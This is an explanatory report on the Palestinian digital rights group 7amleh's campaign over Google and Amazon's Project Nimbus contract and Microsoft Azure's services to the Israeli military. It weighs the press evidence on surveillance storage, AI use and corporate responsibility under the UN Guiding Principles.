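# 7amleh's campaign over Big Tech's cloud contracts with Israel: Project Nimbus, Microsoft Azure and the tech-worker movement

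## What is 7amleh, and why does a digital rights group campaign against cloud contracts?

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian non-profit in Haifa, Israel, that campaigns for digital rights such as free expression online, privacy and internet access. Its name means "campaign" in Arabic, and the "7" stands for an Arabic letter pronounced as a heavy *h*. Most of its work concerns social media, where it records the removal of Palestinian posts and the spread of hate speech against Palestinians. It also argues that Google, Amazon and Microsoft share responsibility for human rights violations because they sell cloud services to the Israeli government and military. Cloud services are storage, computing power and software, including AI tools, that customers rent from a provider's data centres.

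The argument became more urgent with the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. 7amleh calls the war a genocide, a charge Israel rejects.

### An organisation built around social media

The Anna Lindh Foundation, which lists civil society groups around the Mediterranean, says 7amleh was founded in 2013. Nadim Nashif, its executive director and co-founder, is a community organiser who had earlier founded Baladna, an association for Arab youth, and the youth wing of Balad, an Arab political party in Israel, according to *Nadim Nashif*, a profile from the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka.

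Israeli law requires such groups to disclose foreign state funding, so 7amleh states on its *About Us* page that most of its money comes from "foreign governmental entities". NGO Monitor, a hostile critic of 7amleh, puts the group's 2022 income at 4.4 million shekels (roughly $1.3 million) in its profile *7amleh*, and lists Switzerland, Norway, Germany and the Open Society Foundation among the donors.

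In its early years 7amleh mainly taught activists to use social media. Nashif told APC, an international network of internet-rights groups, about training residents of an unrecognised village in the Naqab (Negev) to document abuses, and about a first count of incitement against Palestinians on Israeli social media. Since 2021, the group has done its monitoring through 7or, an observatory where users report what has happened to their posts and accounts.

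In its 2024 annual report, 7amleh said it had supported 8,019 people. This total adds together 5,002 trainees, 1,200 people at its yearly forum, 850 at webinars and public events, and 967 who received help through 7or, so some people may be counted more than once. 7amleh also published 18 reports and position papers. Through 7or, it recorded 3,576 violations, of which 797 were cases of censorship and 2,779 involved violent content. The censorship cases reflect the complaint that platforms delete too much Palestinian speech, and the violent content cases reflect the complaint that they leave up too much speech attacking Palestinians. In 566 cases, 7amleh got an account or page secured or restored, or violent content taken down.

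7amleh reported 3,465 violations and 13 major research outputs for 2025. Its latest count, in the *July – September 2026 Quarterly Report*, is much lower, at 308 violations for the three months.

These numbers don't cover cloud computing. Users can see that a post has vanished and report it, but nobody in Gaza can see which data centre holds a recording of their phone call. 7amleh therefore has no equivalent of 7or for cloud contracts and relies on journalists, leaked documents and company employees.

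### How cloud contracts entered the work

Surveillance connects digital rights to cloud contracts. In December 2023 7amleh published a report on Israel's surveillance industry, and two months later a position paper on how AI technologies affect Palestinian lives. *Palestinian Digital Rights, Genocide, and Big Tech Accountability* (2024), a 35-page brief published that September, combines these topics with 7amleh's older work on platforms. In it, 7amleh argues that privacy is a digital right like free expression, that mass surveillance violates it, and that the intercepted data then feeds the software the Israeli military uses to pick targets. Somebody has to store and process that data, and 7amleh holds that a commercial provider that does so has a human rights problem of its own.

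At a webinar on the brief, Jalal Abukhater, 7amleh's advocacy manager, spoke of wanting "to document a new frontier". APC covered the webinar under the brief's title.

The cloud remains a small part of what 7amleh publishes. It takes up about two of the brief's 35 pages. Most of the others cover censorship, hate speech, advertising, disinformation, facial recognition, drones and telecommunications blackouts. 7amleh's (2024) press release about the brief focused on censorship and mentioned no cloud contract. Its annual report for that year does not name Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's contract with Google and Amazon.

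7amleh (2025) reported monthly meetings with Google in 2025 that covered topics including "militarized technologies". That year it also raised with Microsoft the services the company provides to the Israeli military. But 7amleh's report on the first half of 2026 was mostly about Meta, PayPal and place names on Microsoft's maps, and mentioned neither Nimbus nor Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform (7amleh, 2026). Publications are an imperfect measure of its work because they leave out what it says to companies in private. 7amleh has some access to technology companies as a member of the Global Network Initiative, which brings them together with rights groups and includes Google and Microsoft.

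### What a military can do with a commercial cloud

The most detailed account of the process comes from an Associated Press investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). It draws on internal company data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials, including an intelligence officer who works with the systems. Based on this reporting, the sequence runs roughly as follows.

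1. The military intercepts phone calls, texts and audio messages and stores them on rented servers.
2. Software transcribes the speech and translates the Arabic into Hebrew.
3. Analysts search the resulting text. The officer used Azure to find conversations between two people inside a 50-page document, and to find people giving each other directions.
4. The military checks the results against its own targeting systems, for instance to work out the location that those directions describe. Data from the targeting systems can also go the other way, to be checked against the intercepted material.

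The first three steps are ordinary commercial services, and a hospital or a bank could buy the same storage, transcription and search. The fourth step uses the military's own software. Much of the dispute over responsibility is about how far a company that sells the first three is responsible for the fourth.

The Israeli military went to outside suppliers because its surveillance data from Gaza had outgrown its own servers, according to an August 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, summarised by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. The investigation found that some of the data had moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Data Center Dynamics, reporting on the same investigation, wrote that the material included billions of audio files and that the military used it on rare occasions to confirm air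 strikes. Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the military's computing unit, confirmed the use of commercial clouds at a conference in July 2024, according to Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

Mednick and colleagues found that the Israeli military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled since just before the October 2023 attack, to more than 13.6 petabytes in July 2024. That is about 350 times the memory needed to hold every book in the Library of Congress. They also found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the pre-attack level. They gave no baseline for AI use, so the storage figure is probably the better guide to scale.

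7amleh goes further in its brief, claiming that Israel "would struggle" to run its data-driven military technologies without companies like Google and Amazon. Its source is an opinion article by Eric Sype, 7amleh's own US national organiser. The journalism supports a weaker claim, that the military's servers were overloaded and it relied heavily on commercial ones. The usage figures cannot show whether the military could have bought or built the capacity elsewhere, or how quickly.

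The Israeli military told the AP that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer had seen targeting errors based on faulty machine translation into Hebrew. The military says that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently, and that the tools have often reduced civilian casualties. By the time of the AP's report in February 2025, health ministries in Gaza and Lebanon had counted more than 50,000 dead, though the number of strikes that depended on any particular software can't be determined from that toll.

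### Lavender and the Gospel

Two of the Israeli military's targeting systems, Lavender and the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), come up often in this debate. Lavender gathers data about a person and estimates whether he belongs to Hamas, according to *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The Gospel proposes buildings and facilities to bomb, and The Conversation cites a +972 report that it does so "almost automatically".

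Lavender became public in April 2024, when +972 and Local Call published an account that Fortune (2024) and many others picked up. The two outlets' sources, whom 7amleh cites, said that 37,000 people had been marked as potential targets. The Israeli military was more open about the Gospel and advertised its speed, as Brumfiel (2023) reported for NPR in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*. People dispute how much human judgment is involved between the systems' output and a strike.

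The reporting does not show that Google, Amazon or Microsoft built either system. The AP describes the targeting systems as in-house, and 7amleh attributes Lavender to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. The documented connection is that the military stores and processes intelligence on commercial clouds and can then compare it with the output of its own systems.

### Two separate supply arrangements

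Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its defence establishment. It is meant to give the whole state a common cloud. Google has said the work serves civilian ministries such as finance, health and education and is not directed at weapons or intelligence, but 7amleh disputes this description.

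Microsoft is not a party to Nimbus, but it sells Azure to Israeli military bodies under its own agreements. The military has also had access to OpenAI's models through Azure, although OpenAI says it has no partnership with Israel's military. Microsoft first publicly acknowledged its role in the war in an unsigned blog post in May 2025, according to Fortune. It later reduced some of the military's access after reports of mass surveillance, according to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, an AP story in Value the Markets.

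Nimbus is a government-wide contract, so its critics have to show which parts of it the military uses, and for what. With Azure, the military is plainly the customer, so the argument is about how it used the product and what Microsoft knew.

### Responsibility, and the narrower meaning of complicity

7amleh judges companies by the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, every company should carry out human rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people that is connected to its business. 7amleh writes of "obligations" under the Principles, which is a little strong because they are not legally binding in themselves, though some countries have put parts of them into law.

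Few technology companies have shown that they do this for Gaza. At the webinar that APC covered, Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks corporate conduct, said that her organisation had asked 104 of them about their due diligence there and that three had answered in full. A company that did not answer may still have done due diligence, but the Principles also expect companies to be able to show what they have done.

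The Principles distinguish three degrees of involvement in a harm, and what a company must do depends on which one applies. They use "leverage" to mean the ability to change another party's behaviour.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own actions bring about the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | Its actions help or encourage someone else to do the harm | End its contribution, use leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and provide or help provide a remedy |
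| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm, and the company's products or services connect it to that harm without its having contributed | Use leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails; it need not provide the remedy itself |

A cloud provider might rent storage to an intelligence agency and later discover that the agency has filled it with recordings of a whole population's phone calls. The provider did not cause the violation, because it did not intercept the calls. If it sold a standard product and had no reason to suspect this use, it is directly linked to the violation and should investigate, enforce its terms of service and, if nothing else works, cut the agency off. If its engineers helped design the archive knowing what it would hold, the provider contributed to the violation.

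A harder case lies between these, in which a provider learns about the recordings from a newspaper and renews the contract anyway. The UN human rights office addressed a similar problem in 2017, in advice about banks. It said that a business that knows of a continuing harm and takes no reasonable steps can move over time from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. A provider that says it didn't check has a poor defence, because due diligence requires checking. But cloud providers generally promise customers that they will not inspect stored data, and digital rights groups would normally want them to keep that promise.

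7amleh's campaigning uses "complicity" as a broad moral charge, but the term is much narrower in court. According to the official commentary on the Guiding Principles, the usual test in international criminal law is knowingly providing practical help that has a substantial effect on the commission of a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that the recordings served a crime, that the accused knew this, and that the rented storage made a substantial difference. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and its statute refers to help given for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which may be even harder to prove.

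Civil claims can face a similar obstacle. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a suit by relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman. It held that running services that were open to almost anyone, and that the group's supporters also used, did not amount to knowing and substantial help with that attack. Off-the-shelf storage looks rather like those services, more so than an archive that a provider built to order for an intelligence agency.

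7amleh words this point more carefully in its brief than in its slogans, writing of "potential complicity" and of companies that "could be implicated" whether "knowingly or inadvertently". A company that helped inadvertently may still have to act under the Guiding Principles, but it would not meet the criminal test, which requires knowledge.

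## What does 7amleh say about Project Nimbus, and does the evidence support it?

In its September 2024 brief, 7amleh bases its case against Project Nimbus mostly on press reports. It never sets the argument out step by step, but the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Israel's way of fighting in Gaza, with mass surveillance, AI targeting and autonomous weapons, needs a great deal of storage and computing power.
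2. Google and Amazon supply that power through Nimbus.
3. The military has used it in the war.
4. The companies knew, or should have known, that this would happen.
5. They may therefore share responsibility for the violations that followed.

7amleh hedges its conclusion and barely argues its premise about what Google knew. The phrase "knowingly or inadvertently" leaves that question open, and the best evidence on it came out only after 7amleh published the brief.

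The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim about computing power. Col. Racheli Dembinsky of the military's computing unit said in her July 2024 speech that the army had switched on every spare server in its warehouses and set up another data centre before it turned to commercial providers. Anatoly Kushnir, co-founder of an Israeli company that helps military units move to the cloud, said the army used to wait months or years to build a service it lacked. Both accounts, which come from the +972 investigation that Responsible Statecraft reposted, suggest that commercial clouds saved the military a lot of time.

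### The customers

7amleh misidentifies one of the customers. It writes that Google and Amazon collaborate with the Israeli army and "the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs", but the Time article it cites is about Google's deal with the Defence Ministry. The Foreign Ministry may well use Nimbus too, since the contract covers the whole government. The mistake still weakens 7amleh's case, because a deal with the Defence Ministry is much more awkward for Google than one with the Foreign Ministry.

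Israel was open about the military's place in the contract. Its Finance Ministry announced in 2021 that Nimbus would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others", according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*, published in May 2024. In December 2024, The New York Times reported on documents prepared for Google's executives, in a story that the Deccan Herald ran in India as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. The documents showed that Google expected $525 million from the Defence Ministry between 2021 and 2028, about 42% of the $1.26 billion it expected in total, and $208 million from the rest of the central government. These are forecasts, so actual spending may be quite different.

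7amleh also cites a 63-page Israeli procurement document that names two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), among the bodies that must use Google or Amazon. As The Intercept explained, this applies only if a listed body wants cloud services, in which case it must buy them through Nimbus or ask two government committees for an exemption. The list also includes the Bank of Israel and the airports authority.

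Rafael announced in June 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to AWS. Google sells cloud services to IAI through Nimbus, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Arms companies also need cloud services for routine work such as email and payroll, so these sales show a commercial tie to the arms industry but don't show that Nimbus runs any weapon.

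### Use in the war

The most striking quotation in the brief comes from Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate. "Phenomenal things are happening in battle because of the Nimbus public cloud," he said at a conference on the project in February 2024, adding that he would not share details. 7amleh took the remark from Wired, which got it from Israeli media. The remark matters because Portnoy linked Nimbus by name to combat. But speakers at a conference about a project are likely to praise it, and without the details outsiders can't tell whether he meant targeting, logistics or communications.

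Dembinsky's speech is better evidence of military use than of Nimbus's role in it. +972 and Local Call obtained a recording in which she credited the cloud companies with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Her slides showed the logos of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but Microsoft is not part of Nimbus. She did not say which services the army had bought or how they had helped. The link to Nimbus comes from unnamed security sources, who told the two outlets that most of the military's wartime purchases from Google and Amazon went through the contract.

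Dembinsky also described an internal military cloud as a "weapons platform", with applications for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage. That cloud runs on the army's own servers, and the army told +972 that it had not moved the classified information and attack systems on it to commercial providers.

The same investigation covered the Gaza surveillance data that the Military Intelligence Directorate stores on AWS. One intelligence source worked with two screens, one connected to the army's private systems and the other to AWS. Another described using AWS to find out who was inside a building where a senior Hamas member was hiding among hundreds of refugees and sick people. The army called off that strike because it didn't know where in the building he was and feared further damage to Israel's image. Sources said the data also provided "supplementary information" before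 other strikes, some of which killed many civilians. The sources still rated its operational value as "negligible" compared with the army's internal systems.

7amleh's summary of this reporting omits two qualifications. 7amleh writes that the data "has been used to confirm aerial strikes", but +972 and Local Call reported that this happened on rare occasions. 7amleh also places the AWS data store under the heading "Google and Amazon's Project Nimbus", although the two outlets could not confirm that the military had bought it under that contract.

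A more specific allegation about Amazon followed in November 2026. The Guardian, drawing on leaked documents and military sources, reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, a military department called Rolling Stone notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024 and wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a facial recognition project. The military reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages taken on 7 October and for suspected militants. It is unclear whether the larger project's system ever became operational, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest of coverage in Haaretz.

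An AWS spokesperson told the Guardian that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and denied a separate allegation that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. The military declined to discuss its contracts. If the Guardian's account is right, Amazon supplied an AI tool as well as storage, and its customer had told the company about the photographs. The Jerusalem Post does not connect the upload to Nimbus, so it is still unclear which contract applies. 7amleh does not appear to have commented publicly on the photographs.

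### Google's denial and Amazon's silence

For years, Google has said that Nimbus is for government ministries that accept its terms of service, and that the contract is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. 7amleh believes that Dembinsky's speech contradicts this. The speech certainly contradicts the impression that Google's customers are only health and education officials.

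The denial does not cover military work that is unclassified and unrelated to weapons or intelligence, and "directed at" describes a contract's purpose, which may differ from how customers use it. Internal Google documents that The Intercept obtained fit this narrow reading. They put unclassified work for the Defence Ministry and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, under Nimbus, and classified work under a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond to a question about Natrolite.

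So the denial may accurately describe the written contract, but it is harder to reconcile with wartime practice. +972 found that, since at least October 2023, large cloud companies had been serving army units that handle classified information. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's collection of such allegations includes a Washington Post report that Google Cloud employees had worked directly with the military to deliver AI tools. In 2024 Google also assured The Intercept that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, but in February 2025 it removed the prohibitions on both from its AI Principles.

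Amazon has said far less. It declined to comment on the procurement document and on the New York Times story, and when it does answer, it cites its customers' privacy. In August 2024, EFF publicly asked both companies to explain their part in Nimbus. In April 2026, it wrote that Amazon had ignored all its letters, while Google had repeatedly promised a reply and never sent one. EFF acknowledged that conclusive public proof of specific violations had "not yet emerged for all the companies", which deserves some weight because EFF is a critic of Nimbus.

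### What Google knew before it signed

The evidence that Google knew of the risks is now much stronger than anything 7amleh had in September 2024. In January 2021, about three months before Google won the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the risks and warned that Google's services could contribute to human rights violations or be linked to them, including in the West Bank.

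Google also expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and to be unable to restrict what the Defence Ministry and security agencies moved to the cloud. It would set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who could receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company.

Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military. It also wanted Google to write its AI Principles into the contract, which at the time would have ruled out use for weapons and surveillance. Google did neither, according to the Deccan Herald version of the New York Times story, although it had withheld such tools from sensitive customers in other countries.

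León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a civil claim might depend on whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software risked being used in serious violations. This test is looser than the one for criminal complicity, and the 2021 assessment fits it fairly well. The assessment shows that Google foresaw a general risk, but not that it knew about a particular database or air strike, and it predates the Gaza war by more than two years. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights argued that the war itself matters, because a company has to react when the risk of misuse grows. Courts have almost no precedent for holding a software supplier responsible for a military's atrocities.

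None of these documents comes from inside Amazon, so the case that Amazon knew rests on public warnings, its workers' protests and, if the Guardian is right, the notice it received about the photographs.

### The secret terms

In October 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian published details from leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the Nimbus contract. The Wire, an Indian news site, republished the +972 account. Two of the contract's terms relate directly to what 7amleh wants from the companies.

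One clause prohibits Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to pull out. Microsoft's separate contracts have no such clause, and the company had cut off some of the military's services a month earlier.

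The other term applies when a foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount in shekels is the country's dialling code with zeros added to make four digits, so 1,000 means the United States (+1) and 3,900 means Italy (+39). If even that would break the gag order, the company pays 100,000 shekels, which reveals that a handover has taken place but not where. Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands "might collide" with US law. Several legal experts thought the coded payments might comply with the letter of the law, though not its spirit.

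Amazon replied that it has no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google called the suggestion that it was involved in illegal activity "absurd", and told Android Authority that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract". The Finance Ministry said it was baseless to insinuate that it compels companies to break the law, but confirmed that both Amazon and Google are bound by "stringent contractual obligations" and refused to disclose them. Neither company told the reporters whether it had ever sent a coded payment.

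Google's point about requests for proposals is weak because the reporters had a finalised contract as well as tender papers. Still, the record on suspension is not entirely consistent. Google documents reviewed by the New York Times showed that Israel had accepted the company's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. A later internal Google report, obtained by The Intercept, may explain part of the difference. In it, Google noted that any conflict between its own terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way "most advantageous to the customer". Google may therefore have a right to suspend customers that the rest of the contract overrides. Publishing the contract would settle whether it does.

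### The figures in *Hashtag Palestine 2025*

*Hashtag Palestine 2025*, 7amleh's annual report (Qadi, 2026), updates the case on Nimbus in one paragraph. The paragraph's main claim, that Google knew it could not fully monitor how its tools were used, matches The Intercept's reporting. It also includes two figures that are easy to misread, 23 years and $3.3 billion, which both appear in the Intercept article Qadi cites.

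| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | Announced value of Nimbus for both companies | Israel Hayom (2021) |
| $1.26 billion | Google's own forecast of its Nimbus revenue over seven years, including local governments and some health care providers | Deccan Herald |
| $3.3 billion | Google's forecast for an Israeli data centre from 2023 to 2027, including private customers such as banks and the drug maker Teva | The Intercept |
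| 23 years | Longest possible term, if Israel extends the initial seven years | Israel Hayom |

Qadi correctly attributes the $3.3 billion to "military, financial, and corporate clients", but because the figure appears in a paragraph about Nimbus, a reader could easily take it for the value of the contract. Qadi lists the 23-year term among the revelations from "new internal documents", although a Google Cloud executive had announced it in May 2021. Qadi also writes that Google may not respond to foreign legal requests without Israeli approval, but Google's document required consultation, and approval only "in some cases".

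These errors are small, but the paragraph makes a larger one by leaving out the ban on suspension and the coded payments. Both had been public for about three months and would have helped 7amleh's argument more than either figure.

### Can a cloud company give the guarantee 7amleh wants?

In the 2024 brief, 7amleh asks technology companies to commission and publish independent human rights impact assessments and to disclose their contracts with states, "especially police and military". It also asks them to guarantee that services with a "known weaponized use case" are not helping anyone commit war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's executive director, told +972 that companies should "make sure that their products are not used to harm people".

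Neither the recommendations nor those in *Hashtag Palestine 2025* include cancelling Nimbus. 7amleh does not appear to have demanded cancellation in its own name elsewhere, although this is the main aim of No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign of Google and Amazon workers and outside groups. The 2026 list is milder than the earlier one. Qadi keeps the call for impact assessments and asks companies not to deploy military technologies in ways that could facilitate violations, but drops the request to disclose military contracts.

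Google could publish an assessment, since it paid for a review of the deal in 2021. But the board of its parent company, Alphabet, opposed a 2025 shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how the company checks customers' use of its technology, saying existing oversight was enough. Disclosing the contract would be harder because Israel treats it as confidential.

To give the guarantee honestly, a provider has to know what the customer is doing and be able to stop it. Under the reported terms of Nimbus, Google and Amazon have little ability to do either, though "no visibility" is probably too strong. A cloud company measures its customers' use of each service to bill them, so it could notice, without opening any images, that a military account was running facial recognition on millions of them. It would not learn whether the military was searching for hostages or for people to kill.

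Business for Social Responsibility's advice avoids some of this difficulty, because a company that never sells AI tools to a military doesn't need to monitor how the military uses them. The military would still have cloud storage, which is mainly what its intelligence archive on AWS requires. Withholding tools was also much easier in 2021 than it is now, because Google would now need Israel's consent or have to risk the penalties. If Israel refused, a company that took 7amleh's guarantee seriously would have to leave the contract, which 7amleh has not asked for.

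EFF wants Google and Amazon to commit to suspending or restricting services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm, without waiting for definitive proof. This demand is more workable because a company could make that commitment without seeing everything its customer does. But if the leaked terms are accurate, honoring it would put Google or Amazon in breach of contract.

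## What have 7amleh and its partners demanded of Microsoft, and what has Microsoft done?

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender in 2021, so it never accepted the contract's reported ban on suspending services and was freer than Google and Amazon to cut off a military customer. In September 2025 it cut off some services to one, a day before 7amleh and five other groups wrote to demand a cutoff.

### From "no evidence" to a partial cut-off

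In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that after interviewing dozens of employees, reviewing documents and hiring an outside firm, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI tools to target or harm people in Gaza. It described the Israeli Ministry of Defense as an ordinary commercial customer, but said it had also given some emergency help with rescuing hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

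The company also said its reviews could not cover software running on the military's own machines or government cloud services from other providers. Neither limit explains what the reviews missed, because that was on Azure itself.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported, drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence, that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit could already intercept calls in Gaza and the West Bank, but its own servers had room only for those of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, whereas Azure let it keep everyone's. The system began operating in 2022 and typically held calls for about a month, so officers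 could listen to earlier calls by people who had only just come to their attention. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* takes its title from a slogan that staff in the unit used for the scale they wanted.

How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in November 2021. Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and apparently did not mention phone calls. Microsoft says Nadella attended for ten minutes and did not discuss what the data contained. According to Microsoft's record of the meeting, which The Guardian saw, Nadella suggested that the unit start with certain workloads and gradually move towards putting 70% of its data on Azure.

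The evidence is stronger for lower-level employees. Documents suggest that Microsoft engineers, who were in daily contact with the unit while building extra security for it, understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," one intelligence source said of Microsoft's staff in Israel. Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and had not helped to build a surveillance system. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry Azure and AI services.

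If the engineers understood what they were helping to store, Microsoft's role looks more like contributing to a harm than being directly linked to it under the UN Guiding Principles. That judgment depends largely on whether what staff in Israel knew counts as the company's knowledge.

Microsoft opened a new review on 15 August under the law firm Covington & Burling and promised to publish its factual findings. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He did not name the unit or list the services, and said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel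 would continue. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the board later told shareholders that some of the ministry's use had violated Microsoft's terms.

The reviewers found enough evidence to act on in Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the military's files. This weakens Amazon's defence that it has no "visibility" into what customers do. But Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider's business records may be enough to confirm a suspicion someone else has raised, but much less useful for detecting misuse in the first place.

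### The letter of September 2025

7amleh, Access Now, Amnesty International, EFF, Fight for the Future and Human Rights Watch sent their first joint letter on 26 September, after Microsoft had decided on the cut-off, so the letter cannot have caused it. The groups welcomed the decision as a positive step.

The groups' main demand was that Microsoft suspend business and end relationships with the Israeli military and other government bodies wherever there is evidence that the business contributes to grave abuses, according to 7amleh's *Human Rights Organizations Call for Accountability and Transparency* (2025). This is more than 7amleh appears to have asked of Google and Amazon in its own name. The groups did not ask Microsoft to leave Israel, and they did not specify who would judge the evidence.

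Access Now's *Human rights groups demand answers from Microsoft* applies the demand to all AI, cloud infrastructure, software, hardware and training "used to support surveillance, policing, security, or military activities by Israel", which would include almost all sales to a defence ministry.

The groups also wanted Microsoft to publish the review in full, carry out heightened human rights due diligence, and provide remedy and reparations to Palestinians harmed by the misuse of its technology. They doubted that the review would be thorough because, according to EFF, the same law firm had carried out the earlier one, which found nothing. Microsoft does not name the firm behind the earlier review in its public statements.

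The groups set a deadline of 10 October and published the letter that day. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) records that Microsoft had said it planned to respond at the end of the month, once it was further along with its investigation. Seven months later, the groups wrote that they were still waiting.

### The letter of May 2026

The second letter is dated 7 May 2026, according to EFF's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026). Human Rights Watch did not sign it, and the letter gives no reason. The other five groups had learned that Covington had finished its work, and they made four demands, set out in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*:

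1. Publish the findings in full, including which military bodies and services the review examined and what Microsoft will do about them.
2. Suspend business, and responsibly end relationships, with Israeli bodies where there is evidence that it contributes to grave abuses and international crimes.
3. Remove Microsoft's tools and knowledge from the reach of those bodies, so that any technology left behind cannot play a part in abuses.
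4. Examine all related contracts with Israeli authorities and take measures such as ending supplies that support surveillance, security or military activities, whether by Israel or by any other state committing mass violations.

The third demand is the hardest to meet because Microsoft can't take back what its engineers have taught a customer's engineers, even if it closes the customer's account.

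Most of the nine questions that follow repeat the September letter. The groups ask what ties Microsoft still has with Unit 8200, what business it has suspended, when it will publish the review, and how it has investigated further after missing the surveillance the first time. They also ask whether it has done heightened due diligence, whether it has consulted affected people or experts on their behalf, whether it has limited access to the AI tools the military used, and whether it will assess and report on high-risk uses in war zones. Finally, they ask how Microsoft will provide remedy. Whether it owes any under the Guiding Principles depends on what its staff knew, which is disputed.

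### Where the letter's figures come from

The figures in the letter come from journalism, most of it based on leaked documents, and they measure quite different things.

The August 2025 investigation reported that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025. +972 Magazine cautioned that it was impossible to tell how much belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. In their letter, the groups use the figure to show the scale of the surveillance archive, but the reporting does not establish that scale. The Guardian's equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio is a conversion, not a count of recordings.

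The groups also cite the AP's figure of 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) for the military's data on Microsoft's servers in July 2024. That figure is a year older than the one for the Netherlands and is not limited to that country. The 15% difference between them therefore does not show that the military's data shrank, and nobody has reported that it did. Neither figure separates phone calls from the other data the military stores.

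The **64-fold rise in AI use** compares the military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools in March 2024 with September 2023, the last full month before the war. The figure comes from leaked files that the Guardian covered in January 2025, in an article that Palestina Komitee reposted as *Revealed*. It measures how much the military used the tools but doesn't show what it used them for. The letter gives no starting amount, so even after a 64-fold rise, the total may have been small. The AP's figure for the same month was nearly 200 times the pre-attack level. The two calculations may use different baselines or count different tools, and they can't be reconciled without the underlying amounts.

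Storage grew much more slowly. The groups cite a 60% rise in average monthly use between the four months before the war and its first six months. Drop Site News' *The Israeli Military Is One of Microsoft's Top AI Customers* reports a rise of more than 155% from June 2023 to April 2024. Both figures may be right, since the first compares averages and the second compares two points in time.

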